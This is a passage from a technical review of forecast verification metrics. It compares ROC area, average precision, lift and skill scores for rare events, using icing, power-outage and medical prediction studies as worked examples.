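Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply directly to this literature in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, arguing that rarity itself does not inflate the ROC area. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases with base rates of 50%, 10% and 1%, drawing the non-events' scores from the same distribution each time. Each classifier's ROC area stayed the same at all three base rates, while its AP changed drastically.

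They then took real data showing which parts of an antibody bind to its target, and added non-events in two ways. When they added random samples of the existing non-events, AP changed and the ROC area did not. When they added copies of the lowest-scoring non-event, the ROC area rose and AP did not change. This explains why their results differ from those of Sofaer and colleagues, who had added places far outside the species' range.

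Extending a winter record through the summer adds easy non-events, while moving the forecast to a ridge with similar weather but fewer icing hours is closer to random sampling. Rare events therefore don't always inflate the ROC area, but a high area over a full year may still be due in large part to easy summer non-events. Readers may also misread the plot, because a ROC area of 0.95 measures how well the forecast ranks events above non-events, and they can't infer from it what share of alerts will be true.

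### ROC areas from ensemble forecasts

Weather ensembles can have the opposite problem, a ROC area that is too low. In *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events*, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson (2021) studied how the 50-run ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted more than 50 mm of rain in a day, an event with a base rate of about 1%. Often none of the runs produced that much rain, so the forecast was 0% on many days with the event as well as on most days without it. No threshold separates these tied days, so the usual calculation closes the curve with a long straight line to the upper right corner.

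As a rule of thumb, half of the ROC curve is missing when the base rate is one divided by the number of runs in the ensemble, or 2% for 50 runs. The measured ROC area dropped once the base rate fell below 3%, but not when Ben Bouallègue and Richardson fitted a smooth curve through the points or used the ensemble's average rainfall to rank the days with a 0% forecast.

Because of these gaps, one forecast can score higher than another without being more skilful. Forecasting one day ahead instead of five raised the ROC area by 4.8%, a real gain in skill. Adding random scatter to the rainfall in each five-day run, to represent local differences, raised it by 4.5%, and making two random draws per run instead of one brought the gain to 7.9%. The scatter added no information about which days would be wet, and the area under the fitted curve did not change. The ROC area rose because fewer days were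 tied at zero. As with AP, two icing ensembles can therefore be compared fairly only if both have the same set of possible probabilities.

### When the two areas must agree

A precision-recall curve and a ROC curve for the same forecasts are calculated from the same confusion matrices. Because the numbers of events and non-events are fixed, a point on one plot determines the point on the other, except where recall is zero. Davis and Goadrich used this to prove that one curve is nowhere below another on the ROC plot if and only if the same is true on the precision-recall plot.

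The proof uses the same reasoning as the comparison of the two fissure filters. At equal recall, the forecast with fewer false alarms has both higher precision and a lower false positive rate. If one icing model is better at every level of recall, both plots show it, no matter how rare icing is.

The areas can disagree only when the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 events and 2,000 non-events:

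| | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Second ranking | 0.875 | 0.038 |

The first ranking puts more than half of the events near the top and the others far down. On average, an event has about 374 non-events above it in the first ranking and 250 in the second. A utility with few crews would want the first ranking. One that must find nearly every event may do better with the second, although it would have to accept many false alarms. Both rankings have the same base rate, so the rarity of the event is not a reason to prefer either one.

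### Which mistakes count most

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, describe the difference more precisely. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over the events. For each event, one lowers the threshold until the forecast catches it and then notes the false positive rate (FPR). With E for the average over events,

ROC area = 1 − E[FPR]

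precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR / share of cases flagged]

The second formula divides each false positive rate by the share of all cases that are alerts at that threshold. The same false positive rate therefore counts for more at a high threshold, where alerts are few. Multiplied by (1 − π), the quotient is the share of alerts that are false, or one minus precision. The 20-case example gives:

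| Rank of event | False alarms | False positive rate | Share of cases flagged | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.118 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.412 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mean | | 0.176 | | 0.40 |

Subtracting the two means from 1 gives the ROC area of 0.82 and the AP of 0.60.

Their second theorem concerns the smallest possible correction, swapping an event with the non-event ranked directly above it. Every such swap corrects exactly one pair, so it adds the same amount to the ROC area, 1/51 (0.020) in the example. The gain in AP depends on the rank at which the swap occurs. Moving the icing hour at rank 4 to rank 3 adds 0.056, while moving the one at rank 10 to rank 9 adds only 0.011.

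McDermott and colleagues state that a swap higher in the list always adds more to the precision-recall area. For AP this is usually but not always true. Moving the *i*-th of *R* events from rank *n* to rank *n* − 1 adds *i* / (*R* × *n* × (*n* − 1)). This gain usually shrinks further down the list, but it also grows with *i*. If the events are at ranks 5, 6 and 8, moving the last one up one rank adds 0.018, while moving the first one up one rank adds 0.017.

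"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" concludes that the choice between the curves depends on which mistakes matter to the user, and that class imbalance alone is not enough reason to prefer one. The paper also reports a search of more than 1.5 million papers, which found 424 claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The usual citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at precision-recall curves but did not say that the area under them was a better score.

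### Icy and mild sites in one ranking

When a data set combines groups with different base rates, this weighting favors corrections in the groups with higher base rates. Good forecasts give low probabilities to cases from groups where events are rare, so those cases rank low in the list, where corrections add little to AP. The third theorem of McDermott and colleagues covers an extreme case with two groups. If the forecasts for one group are perfectly calibrated and its base rate approaches zero, the swap that raises the precision-recall area most is almost certain to involve two cases from the other group.

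They tested the effect on artificial data with base rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other. A program improved a ranking of 200 cases per group over 50 steps, each time making the swap that most raised the chosen measure. Both groups improved about equally when that measure was the ROC area, but the gains went mainly to the 5% group when it was the precision-recall area. In a more realistic version with 100 cases per group, the program chose the best of 15 random reshufflings at each step. Choosing by the precision-recall area made the ranking within the 1% group worse than at the start. A group of 100 cases with a base rate of 1% has about one event, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

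The effect was mild when McDermott and colleagues compared groups by sex and race in four real data sets. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but across all eight comparisons, the precision-recall area favored the higher-rate group more strongly as the difference in base rates grew. Base rates can differ more between icing sites than they did between these groups, since a ridge may have many times as much ice as a valley.

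In an invented example, a utility pools 1,000 hourly forecasts from each of two such sites, and all the probabilities are well calibrated.

| Forecast probability | Site | Hours | Icing hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ridge | 160 | 80 |
| 10% | valley | 80 | 8 |
| 2.4% | ridge | 840 | 20 |
| 0.2% | valley | 920 | 2 |

Suppose a better model moves 40 ice-free hours from the higher to the lower probability at one of the sites.

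| Model | AP | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.409 | 0.912 |
| Better in the valley | 0.416 | 0.917 |
| Better on the ridge | 0.536 | 0.923 |

The improvement in the valley removes more than half of its false alarms at the 10% level, and the share of correct alerts there doubles to 20%. Yet AP rises by only 0.006, while improving the same number of hours on the ridge raises it by 0.127. ROC area rises by 0.005 for the valley and 0.011 for the ridge. A team that selects models by pooled AP would therefore have little reason to work on the valley. This is acceptable if one set of crews goes wherever ice is most likely, but not if the valley has its own operator.

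Pooling also distorts the ROC area. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson, citing Hamill and Juras, warn that a forecaster can raise a pooled score just by knowing which regions are wet. In the two-site example, someone who always forecasts 10% on the ridge and 1% in the valley gets a ROC area of 0.72 without looking at the weather. Scoring each site separately avoids both distortions, although a mild site may have too few icing hours for a stable result.

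### The dispute since 2024

Medical statisticians have taken the strongest position against precision-recall areas. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) see "no grounds to call AUROC [the ROC area] misleading". They argue that critics fault it for omitting costs, when it was only meant to measure how well a model separates events from non-events. They object that the precision-recall area mixes this separation with the base rate and, by ignoring correct negatives, involves an indirect assumption about costs. They recommend reporting the ROC area together with calibration and a measure of the benefit to decisions.

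*ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the opposite advice, calling the precision-recall area "far more informative" when a disease is rare. But that area may also be a poor guide for users who care about precision and recall. In *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, Flach and Kull found that it can easily favor models with a lower expected F1 score, a common average of precision and recall. They propose rescaling both axes before computing the area.

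In a 2025 contest described in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 11 teams competed to detect early cancer in images of the esophagus. The organizers scored the entries on 1,000 resampled test sets with 100 normal images for each cancer image, using precision at 90% recall as their main measure. One team ranked first on this measure in 60% of the resampled sets and on ROC area in about the same share. A different team usually ranked first on AP.

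On the full test set, where about 12% of the images showed cancer, AP ranked the contest's winner first. So the order changed with the base rate, as it can when curves cross. For users who needed high recall at a low base rate, the ROC area was the better guide to the winner, but it did not indicate how the winner would perform in practice. The winning team's ROC area was 0.920 on the full test set, while its precision at 90% recall was only 3.5% at 100 to 1.

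The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves depend only on the order of the probabilities, so neither measures whether the probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 changes neither area. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) make a similar point about performance diagrams in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*. They consider the diagrams suitable for judging discrimination but potentially misleading about overall forecast quality.

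### Choosing a measure

AP suits an operator who has few crews and sends them to the most likely sites. McDermott and colleagues also recommend the area under the precision-recall curve where false alarms do much more harm than misses, as long as fairness between groups is not a concern. If the operator can say what share of alarms can be false, the highest recall possible within that limit is a more direct measure. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) uses this measure and rejects the areas under both curves for this purpose. With a limit of 50%, the 20-case example has a recall of 0.67.

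Richardson and colleagues prefer to measure only the part of the area under the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below a limit, which they set at 10%. That limit is too high for rime ice, which has a base rate of 3.68%. At a false positive rate of 10%, 72% of alerts would be false even if the forecast caught every event. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial areas because a fixed limit can correspond to very different decision thresholds.

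McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when missing an event has serious consequences, because events far down the list count for little in AP. But the ROC area gives those events no more weight than others, so it only partly solves the problem. A utility that has to catch 90% of icing events can compare models by their precision at 90% recall, as the cancer contest did. That precision also shows how many wasted trips the utility would have to make.

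AP's dependence on the base rate doesn't affect comparisons between two models tested on the same hours at the same site, because the base rate is the same for both. Comparing forecasts across sites or years is harder because the base rate can differ. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the base rate from AP, dividing AP by it, and rescaling AP between the base rate and 1, but AP still varied with the base rate. The ROC area is better for such comparisons, provided that the non-events are about equally difficult in both datasets. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses the ROC area to compare complications of different frequency and AP for the patients at the top of each list.

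## Lift over random and lift over climatology

An AP of 0.72 is a poor result for an event that occurs 70% of the time and an excellent one for an event that occurs 1% of the time. The simplest way to take this into account is to divide AP by the base rate:

lift over random = AP / π

A constant forecast has an AP equal to π and therefore a lift of 1. A random ranking also has a lift close to 1, unless the data set has so few events that chance pushes the AP well above π. The 20-case example has an AP of 0.60 and a base rate of 0.15, so its lift is 4.

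### What a lift of 4 means

AP averages the precision at every level of recall, from the first event caught to the last, so the lift AP / π is an average too. Bodnar and colleagues report lifts for their icing forecasts and, in an appendix, interpret a lift of 7 as meaning that ice is seven times as common among the hours with the highest forecasts as it is overall. That interpretation fits a different quantity, the precision of one set of alerts divided by the base rate.

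The 20-case example shows the difference:

| Alerts issued | Precision | Precision / base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 4.0 |

An operator who responds only to the top alert does 6.7 times as well as chance. One who responds to enough alerts to catch all three icing hours does twice as well as chance. No number of alerts gives a ratio of 4. Precision usually falls as the number of alerts grows, so the lift tends to understate the quality of the first few alerts and overstate the precision a utility gets if it has to catch nearly every event.

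The ratio at a single threshold is useful if the threshold is reported with it. Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026), in *TailWeather*, call this ratio "enrichment" or "lift" and use it to compare a global record of extreme weather with a catalog of disasters. Each case is one land grid cell on one day. Recorded heat disasters cover 0.104% of all cases and 0.96% of those with the most extreme heat, a ratio of about 9. More than 99% of the hottest cases still have no recorded disaster, which the ratio alone does not show. The ratio rose steadily for all five hazards as the threshold became stricter.

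### The ceiling on lift

AP cannot exceed 1, so lift cannot exceed 1/π. The maximum lift is 27 at a base rate of 3.68%, 11.5 at 8.7%, 7.7 at 13% and only 2 at 50%. A lift of 7 is therefore close to the maximum at a base rate of 13%, but only about a quarter of the maximum at 3.68%.

Rarer events tend to have higher lifts, even when their forecasts are worse. Zhang, Finkel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Explainable AI and Transfer Learning to understand and predict the maintenance*, trained a neural network to predict how long areas of high pressure would persist over the North Atlantic in a simplified model of the atmosphere. About 21% of them lasted at least five days, and the network predicted these with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.87. Only 4.4% lasted at least nine days, and for these both precision and recall were about 0.35. Precision was 3.3 times the base rate for the five-day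 events and 8 times for the nine-day events, although the nine-day forecasts missed a larger share of events and gave more false alarms per hit.

The same pattern appears with AP. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, predicted complications over two years from patients' blood tests and reported lift as AP divided by prevalence. Lift was highest for the rarest diagnoses. It was lowest for bacterial infections (1.5) and cardiovascular disease (1.6), which affected 26% and 30% of cases, so even perfect forecasts would have had lifts of only 3.8 and 3.3. ROC area ranked the diagnoses differently. Fungal infections had a ROC area of 0.75 and a lift of 3.1, while a group of bone marrow disorders had a smaller ROC area, 0.71, and a lift of 6.1, although that lift is very uncertain (95% interval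 1.9 to 15.1).

Lift also depends on which non-events the evaluation includes. At the station with 322 icing hours, adding the ice-free half of the year left AP unchanged but halved the base rate from 7.4% to 3.7%. Because lift is AP divided by the base rate, adding these easy non-events doubled it. Whole-year and winter lifts are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecasts at the same station.

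### The Hydro-Québec icing forecasts

The icing study by Bodnar and colleagues includes two forecasts with almost the same AP but very different lifts. Both come from the Generative Forecasting Transformer (GFT), a 1.5-billion-parameter neural network that the company Silurian AI built and trained on a very large archive of weather data. The team then trained it further on Hydro-Québec's measurements from 2016 to 2023. The resulting model, GFT-HQ, runs every six hours, starting from an analysis of current weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and gives hourly probabilities of ice at each site up to 72 hours ahead.

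For power lines, the observations come from 14 of Hydro-Québec's 40 icing stations. These 14 stand at altitude near steep slopes and mostly record rime. The other 26 are in valleys or near the coast and are more exposed to freezing rain. Each station has a probe that vibrates more slowly as ice builds up on it. When the frequency has dropped by 200 Hz, the station logs one cycle and clears the probe by heating and shaking it. The team converted the cycle counts into a yes or no for each hour. The test period, from January 2024 to May 2025, includes January to May twice, so it has a larger share of cold weather than a full year.

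Using data from 65 masts near wind farms, the team inferred ice on the turbine blades, rather than measuring it directly, when a wind farm produced much less power than it should have in the measured wind. Other causes of lost power can therefore be recorded as ice. The turbine test period runs from January 2024 to January 2025.

Bodnar and colleagues compare GFT-HQ with two baselines, climatology and a physical index based on the work of Lasse Makkonen. The index multiplies wind speed by the amount of liquid water in the air whenever the temperature is between about −13 and 2 °C. It uses a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that includes observations made during the hours being forecast. Forecasters don't have these observations in advance, so the team treats the index as a reference rather than a competitor. The team also describes turning the index into a yes/no signal for each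 24-hour window. If they computed its AP from that signal, the many ties would have lowered the score.

The main target for both kinds of ice is whether any forms at a site within the next 24 hours.

| Forecast of any ice in 24 hours | AP, rime on power lines | AP, turbine icing |
|---|---|---|
| GFT-HQ | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Physical index | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Climatology | 0.37 | 0.62 |

### Recomputing the published lifts

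The study's evaluation protocol gives 3.7% as the base rate for calculating the lift of the rime forecasts. That is the share of single hours with rime. The APs above are for 24-hour windows, which have ice more often because one icy hour is enough. In a separate calculation of costs, the study puts the rate for these windows at 8.7%. The choice between the two rates changes the lift by a factor of more than two:

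| Rime forecast | Published lift | Lift at 8.7% | Lift at 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFT-HQ | 8 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Physical index | 6.1 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Climatology | 3 | 4.3 | 10.0 |

The published lifts for GFT-HQ and the physical index are consistent with dividing AP by the window rate. This is the right base rate because it describes the same cases as AP. Following the protocol literally would give a lift of almost 20 for the model. The published lift of 3 for climatology is not consistent with either rate. It should be 4.3, so the error makes climatology look weaker than it was.

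In the turbine icing study, the published sentence on lift has a multiplication sign but no number. With a base rate of 13%, the lift is 5.6 for GFT-HQ, 4.8 for climatology and 3.8 for the physical index. The study uses 13% for both single-hour forecasts and 24-hour windows. If 13% is the hourly rate, the rate for 24-hour windows must be higher, and the lifts for those windows must be lower.

Dividing one AP by another avoids this problem, because the base rate cancels. GFT-HQ's AP is 1.95 times that of climatology for rime and 1.18 times for turbine icing, whichever base rate is correct.

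### Constant, site and seasonal climatology

Skill means accuracy relative to a reference forecast, and CAWCR's *Forecast Verification* lists random chance, persistence (no change from the latest observation) and climatology as the usual references. But "climatology" can mean forecasts of very different quality. The simplest gives the same probability everywhere and all year, so its AP is the base rate. Others use the event's past frequency at each site, in each month or at each hour of the day. None of these forecasts uses current weather, but those that vary by place or time can have a lift well above 1.

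Suppose a utility has equal numbers of forecasts for a ridge, where 25% of windows have ice, and a valley, where 1% do. The base rate is 13%. Someone who always forecasts 25% on the ridge and 1% in the valley produces a precision-recall curve with two steps. The first step contains every window on the ridge, with a precision of 0.25 and 25/26 of the events. The second adds the valley, which lowers precision to 0.13 and brings in the remaining 1/26:

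AP = 0.25 × 25/26 + 0.13 × 1/26 = 0.245

The lift is 1.9, although this person cannot tell one day from another at either site. With two equally sampled sites, this kind of lift is below 2 as long as both have some ice. It can be much larger with more sites. If one site out of ten has all the ice, naming that site every day gives a lift of 10.

Seasons have the same effect. Suppose all the ice forms in the colder half of the year, when 50% of windows on the ridge and 2% of those in the valley have ice. The annual rates are still 25% and 1%. For an icing model with an AP of 0.73, the last column of the table shows the lift over each kind of climatology.

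| Climatological forecast | AP | Lift over random | Lift of a model with AP 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant rate | 0.130 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| One rate per site | 0.245 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| One rate per season | 0.260 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| One rate per site and season | 0.491 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The model's lift over climatology can thus range from 1.5 to 5.6, depending on the climatology the evaluator chooses. A published lift over climatology needs a description of the reference climatology.

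Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, describe the same problem with two imaginary islands where nobody can predict the weather. Daily temperatures vary around α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the event is a temperature above zero. The forecasts are random draws from each island's own climate, so they should have no skill. But when they pooled 40,000 days from each island, three common scores, including one based on the ROC area, showed positive skill, which grew as α increased. They did not test AP, but the calculation is the same as for the ridge and valley. With α at 1, the event occurs on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, and forecasting each island's rate gives an AP of 0.79 at an overall base rate of 50%.

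Pooling also makes it harder to compare good forecasts. Hamill and Juras note that when the islands' climates differ greatly, every forecast that distinguishes between the islands scores almost perfectly, so a real improvement barely changes the score.

In the cancer study by Lübberstedt and colleagues, the model's ROC area for metastatic disease was 0.61 among patients with multiple myeloma and 0.64 among those with ovarian cancer, but 0.73 for the two combined. One diagnosis in the metastatic disease category affected 28% of the ovarian cases and 1% of the myeloma cases. The team attributes the higher pooled score partly to such differences, which the model could use by identifying the type of cancer.

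Hamill and Juras recommend calculating the score separately for each climate and then averaging the scores, weighted by the number of cases. In the ridge and valley example, the site-average forecast has a lift of 1 at each site, so the average is 1, as it should be. But averaging lifts causes a new problem, because the maximum lift is 4 on the ridge and 100 in the valley. A model with an AP of 0.50 on the ridge and 0.20 in the valley has lifts of 2 and 20, and the mean of 11 depends almost entirely on the valley. It is better to average a score with the same maximum at every site, or to publish the results site by site.

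A climatology can also be too strong a baseline if it is calculated from the test data. Hamill and Juras say that the frequencies should ideally come from independent data, but that forecasters commonly calculate them from the test sample. This makes little difference for one average rate over many years, but it can be a serious error for a detailed climatology. If someone calculates a separate rate for each site and calendar day from a single test year, each rate comes from one window and is either 0 or 1. The resulting climatology has an AP of 1 because it copies the observations.

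### How much of the icing lift is climatology

The climatology in the Hydro-Québec study must vary by site, by time of year or both. A constant rate would have an AP of 0.087 for rime and 0.13 for turbines (if that is the window rate), but the reported values are 0.37 and 0.62. An AP of 0.62 means that at some threshold at least 62% of the windows selected by past frequency alone had ice, so the ice in the turbine record is concentrated at certain sites or in certain parts of the winter. Some of this concentration could come from the way the team inferred icing, since a farm that often produces too little power for other reasons would also have a high rate of inferred icing.

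Lift over random can be split into two factors:

AP / π = (AP of climatology / π) × (AP / AP of climatology)

A model's lift over random is climatology's lift over random multiplied by the model's lift over climatology. This gives 4.3 × 1.95 = 8.3 for rime and 4.8 × 1.18 = 5.6 for turbine icing. Climatology, which needs only a few years of records, therefore provides most of the turbine model's apparent advantage over chance. The physical index does worse than climatology for turbines, with an AP ratio of 0.81, even though its lift over random is 3.8.

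The turbine forecasts can still be useful with a lift of only 1.18 over climatology. Climatology already has an AP of 0.62, so even a perfect model would have a lift of only 1.6. For rime the limit is 2.7. The model also adds day-to-day information that AP on pooled data may not show well. A site-and-season forecast gives almost the same probability on every day of January, so it does not help an operator decide which day to send out a crew. Measuring how well the model picks out the icy days requires scoring it within each site and season.

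### An outage forecast with a similar lift

Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast Lead Time and the Timing of Crew Deployment*, predicted power outages in 2,491 US counties in six-hour windows. A county has an outage event if the number of customers without power is at least 5% of its number of housing units for 24 hours or longer, with short interruptions allowed. The team excluded the 46% of windows that had no outage reports. The predictors came from two AI weather models, GraphCast and FourCastNet, and from data on soil, snow and tree cover. The team trained a set of decision trees on data from 2022, tuned it on 2023 and tested it on 2024.

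In 2024 the base rate was 2.27%. Forecasts 24 hours ahead had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.121. The climatological reference, each county's event rate in 2022, scored 0.047.

| Forecast | Lift over random | Lift of climatology | Lift over climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rime, any in 24 hours | 8.3 | 4.3 | 1.95 |
| Turbine icing, any in 24 hours | 5.6 | 4.8 | 1.18 |
| Outages, 24 hours ahead | 5.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

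The turbine and outage forecasts have almost the same lift over random, but climatology accounts for most of the turbine forecast's lift and a smaller share of the outage forecast's. However, the outage climatology is easier to beat because it is based on a single year and does not vary by season. A climatology with more years and a separate rate for each month would probably have scored higher, and the outage model's lift over it would have been smaller.

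One of the team's tests shows why a model should be compared with climatology as well as the base rate. With only the land data available at the time of issue, the model scored 0.045 at 24 hours, which is twice the base rate but slightly below the county climatology. The team then replaced each county's land data with data from the same county on a random other date. This removed only 23% of the skill, so most of the skill came from lasting differences between counties, such as how many trees they have, rather than from conditions before the storm.

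### Scores with a fixed maximum

The usual alternative to a ratio is a skill score. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the total possible gain. With AP as the measure and a constant forecast as the reference, it is

(AP − π) / (1 − π)

A constant forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1 at any base rate. Replacing π with the AP of climatology gives the share of the gap between climatology and a perfect forecast that the model closes. Boyd and colleagues proposed a third version in 2012 that uses the lowest possible AP as the zero point.

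| Forecast | Zero at base rate | Zero at climatology | Zero at lowest possible AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rime | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Turbine icing | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Outages | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The two icing forecasts have the same score in the first column. Their lifts over random, 8.3 and 5.6, differed because of their base rates. The confusion over the rime base rate also affects the first column much less than the lift. Using the hourly rate instead of the window rate changes the score only from 0.69 to 0.71, but changes the lift from 8 to 20. The icing forecasts differ again in the second column, which accounts for how well climatology already performs. The outage model has the highest lift over climatology of the three, but it closes only 8% of the gap to a perfect forecast. Both figures are correct, and a reader can calculate either one if the publication gives the AP, the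 base rate of the same cases and the AP of a clearly described climatology.

Lift and the first skill score can rank forecasts differently. Golkar and colleagues compared outages from five types of weather. For each type, they combined outage windows with control windows from the same counties and calendar months, which removes much of the advantage of knowing where and when outages are common.

| Hazard | Base rate | AP | Lift | Ceiling | (AP − π) / (1 − π) |
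|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter weather | 9.8% | 0.493 | 5.03 | 10.2 | 0.438 |
| Wind | 9.5% | 0.445 | 4.67 | 10.5 | 0.387 |
| Thunderstorms | 8.3% | 0.321 | 3.89 | 12.0 | 0.260 |
| Flood | 13.8% | 0.378 | 2.74 | 7.2 | 0.278 |
| Tropical cyclones | 17.0% | 0.461 | 2.71 | 5.9 | 0.351 |

Switching from lift to skill score moves tropical cyclones from last to third and thunderstorms from third to last. The team prefers the skill score here because the maximum possible lift for tropical cyclones is low.

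But the skill score also depends on the base rate, in the opposite direction. When Baygin and colleagues lowered the base rate from 50% to 1% and changed nothing else, AP fell from 0.884 to 0.354 and the skill score fell from 0.77 to 0.35, while lift rose from 1.8 to 35. Lift therefore tends to favor rare events, and the skill score tends to favor common ones. Winter weather and wind have nearly equal base rates, so it is reasonable to conclude that the model predicted winter outages better than wind outages. It is uncertain whether the model predicted tropical cyclone outages better than thunderstorm outages. Finding out would require converting both precision-recall curves to the same base rate.

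### The lowest possible average precision

The third column of the skill score table depends on a limit that Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, derived. The worst possible forecast ranks every non-event above every event. By the time it catches its first event, all the non-events are already false alarms. Among *n* cases, it then has (1 − π)*n* false alarms, and at recall *r* it has π*rn* hits. No forecast can have a lower precision at that recall than

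π*r* / (π*r* + 1 − π)

Integrating this expression from *r* = 0 to *r* = 1 gives the smallest possible area under a precision-recall curve:

lowest area = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

For rare events, this minimum is close to half the base rate. It is 0.045 at a base rate of 8.7% and 0.068 at 13%, but rises to 0.31 at 50%. AP has a slightly different minimum that depends on the number of events. In the 20-case example, the worst ranking puts the icing hours at ranks 18, 19 and 20, which gives an AP of (1/18 + 2/19 + 3/20) / 3, or 0.10.

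Boyd and colleagues were concerned about averaging the area under the precision-recall curve over tasks with different base rates. In a film database that researchers often use for testing, one task has a base rate near 50%, so every model scores at least 0.31, while another has a base rate near 5% and a minimum close to zero. They proposed subtracting the minimum from the area and dividing by the difference between the maximum and the minimum. They considered using the base rate as the zero point but rejected it because the lowest possible score would then vary between data sets, and a forecast worse than random would have a negative score, which they found counter-intuitive for an area.

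Neither objection matters much for rare events. When zero is set at the base rate, the lowest possible score is only −0.07 at a base rate of 13%, and it is even closer to zero for rarer events. A negative score is also useful because it shows that the forecast is worse than no forecast. On the scale of Boyd and colleagues, a constant forecast has a positive score, 0.07 at a base rate of 13% and 0.28 at 50%. A forecast scores zero on this scale if it is always wrong, and reversing it would make it perfect.

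Meteorologists also use this version. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2021) used it in *Using Machine Learning to Generate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* to compare forecasts of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind up to two and a half hours ahead, because the three hazards have different base rates. For the first hour, their models scored higher for hail and wind than for tornadoes. A forecast with no skill lies at the base rate, well above the minimum curve, although the team describes a forecast on the minimum curve as having no skill. They did use the base rate as the zero point for another measure, the critical success index. With rare events, the choice of zero point makes little practical difference to AP, as the first and third columns of the skill score table show.

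### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull's precision-recall-gain curves rescale the whole curve instead of the final score. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software package for evaluating medical models, give the two formulas:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

Both gains are 0 when the original value equals the base rate and 1 when it is perfect. Unlike on an ordinary precision-recall plot, straight lines between points are correct on this one. Substituting the identity for precision into the first formula gives a simple result:

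precision gain = 1 − false positive rate / recall

The vertical axis no longer depends on the base rate, but the horizontal axis still does, and for rare events most of its length covers very low recall. The halfway point, a recall gain of 0.5, corresponds to a recall of 2π / (1 + π), which is 7% at a base rate of 3.68%. Half of the plot's width therefore covers recall from 3.7% to 7%, and everything from 50% to 100% recall fits into the last 4%. The area under this curve would be a poor guide for a utility that has to catch most icing events.

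Sutariya and Petersen also found that the area is sometimes undefined. The calculation starts at a recall gain of 0, where recall equals the base rate, and needs a point at or below that recall. Precision is undefined until there is at least one alert, so if the highest-ranked case is an event, the first point on the curve has a recall of one divided by the number of events, which may be above the base rate. In the 20-case example, the first alert catches one of three icing hours, so the curve starts at a recall of 0.33, above the base rate of 0.15.

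Without ties, a data set is at risk of having an undefined area when the number of events is smaller than the square root of the number of cases. A year of daily forecasts for a valley where 1% of days have ice contains about four events, but it would need about 19. Ties among the highest forecasts make the problem more common, because several events can then enter the curve at once. The area is defined if the highest forecast is a false alarm, so the better of two models can be the one without a score. Sutariya and Petersen solve this by measuring only the part of the area above a chosen recall gain. Two models are then comparable only if the evaluator uses the same minimum recall gain for both.

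## Fixed lead times and any-occurrence windows

The lift of the Hydro-Québec rime forecasts depended on whether the base rate counted single hours or 24-hour windows, and the same choice affects every other score. Forecasting ice at 3 p.m. tomorrow is a different task from forecasting ice at any time in the next 24 hours, and a model can do one well and the other badly.

### The two targets

Let *Y*(*s*) be 1 if the event occurs in hour *s* and 0 if it does not. For a forecast issued at hour *t* with a fixed lead time of *L* hours, the target is a single value:

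*Y*(*t* + *L*)

For an any-occurrence window of *H* hours, the target is 1 if the event occurs at least once between hours *t* + 1 and *t* + *H*:

*W*(*t*, *H*) = max[*Y*(*t* + 1), …, *Y*(*t* + *H*)]

A window can also start some time after the forecast is issued. The severe-storm forecasts of Flora and colleagues cover the period from two to six hours after issue, so a tornado in the first hour generally does not count. A window that starts and ends at the same hour is a fixed lead time.

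Different users need different targets. A grid operator who schedules reserve power for each hour needs a fixed lead time to know in which hours the wind farms will lose output. A crew that clears ice from a line will be out for most of a day, so the exact hour matters less and a window is more suitable.

### How often a window contains the event

If the event occurs in a share π of hours, the base rate of an *H*-hour window lies between π and the smaller of *H*π and 100%. It is at least π because a window contains the event whenever its first hour does. It reaches *H*π only if no window contains two hours with the event.

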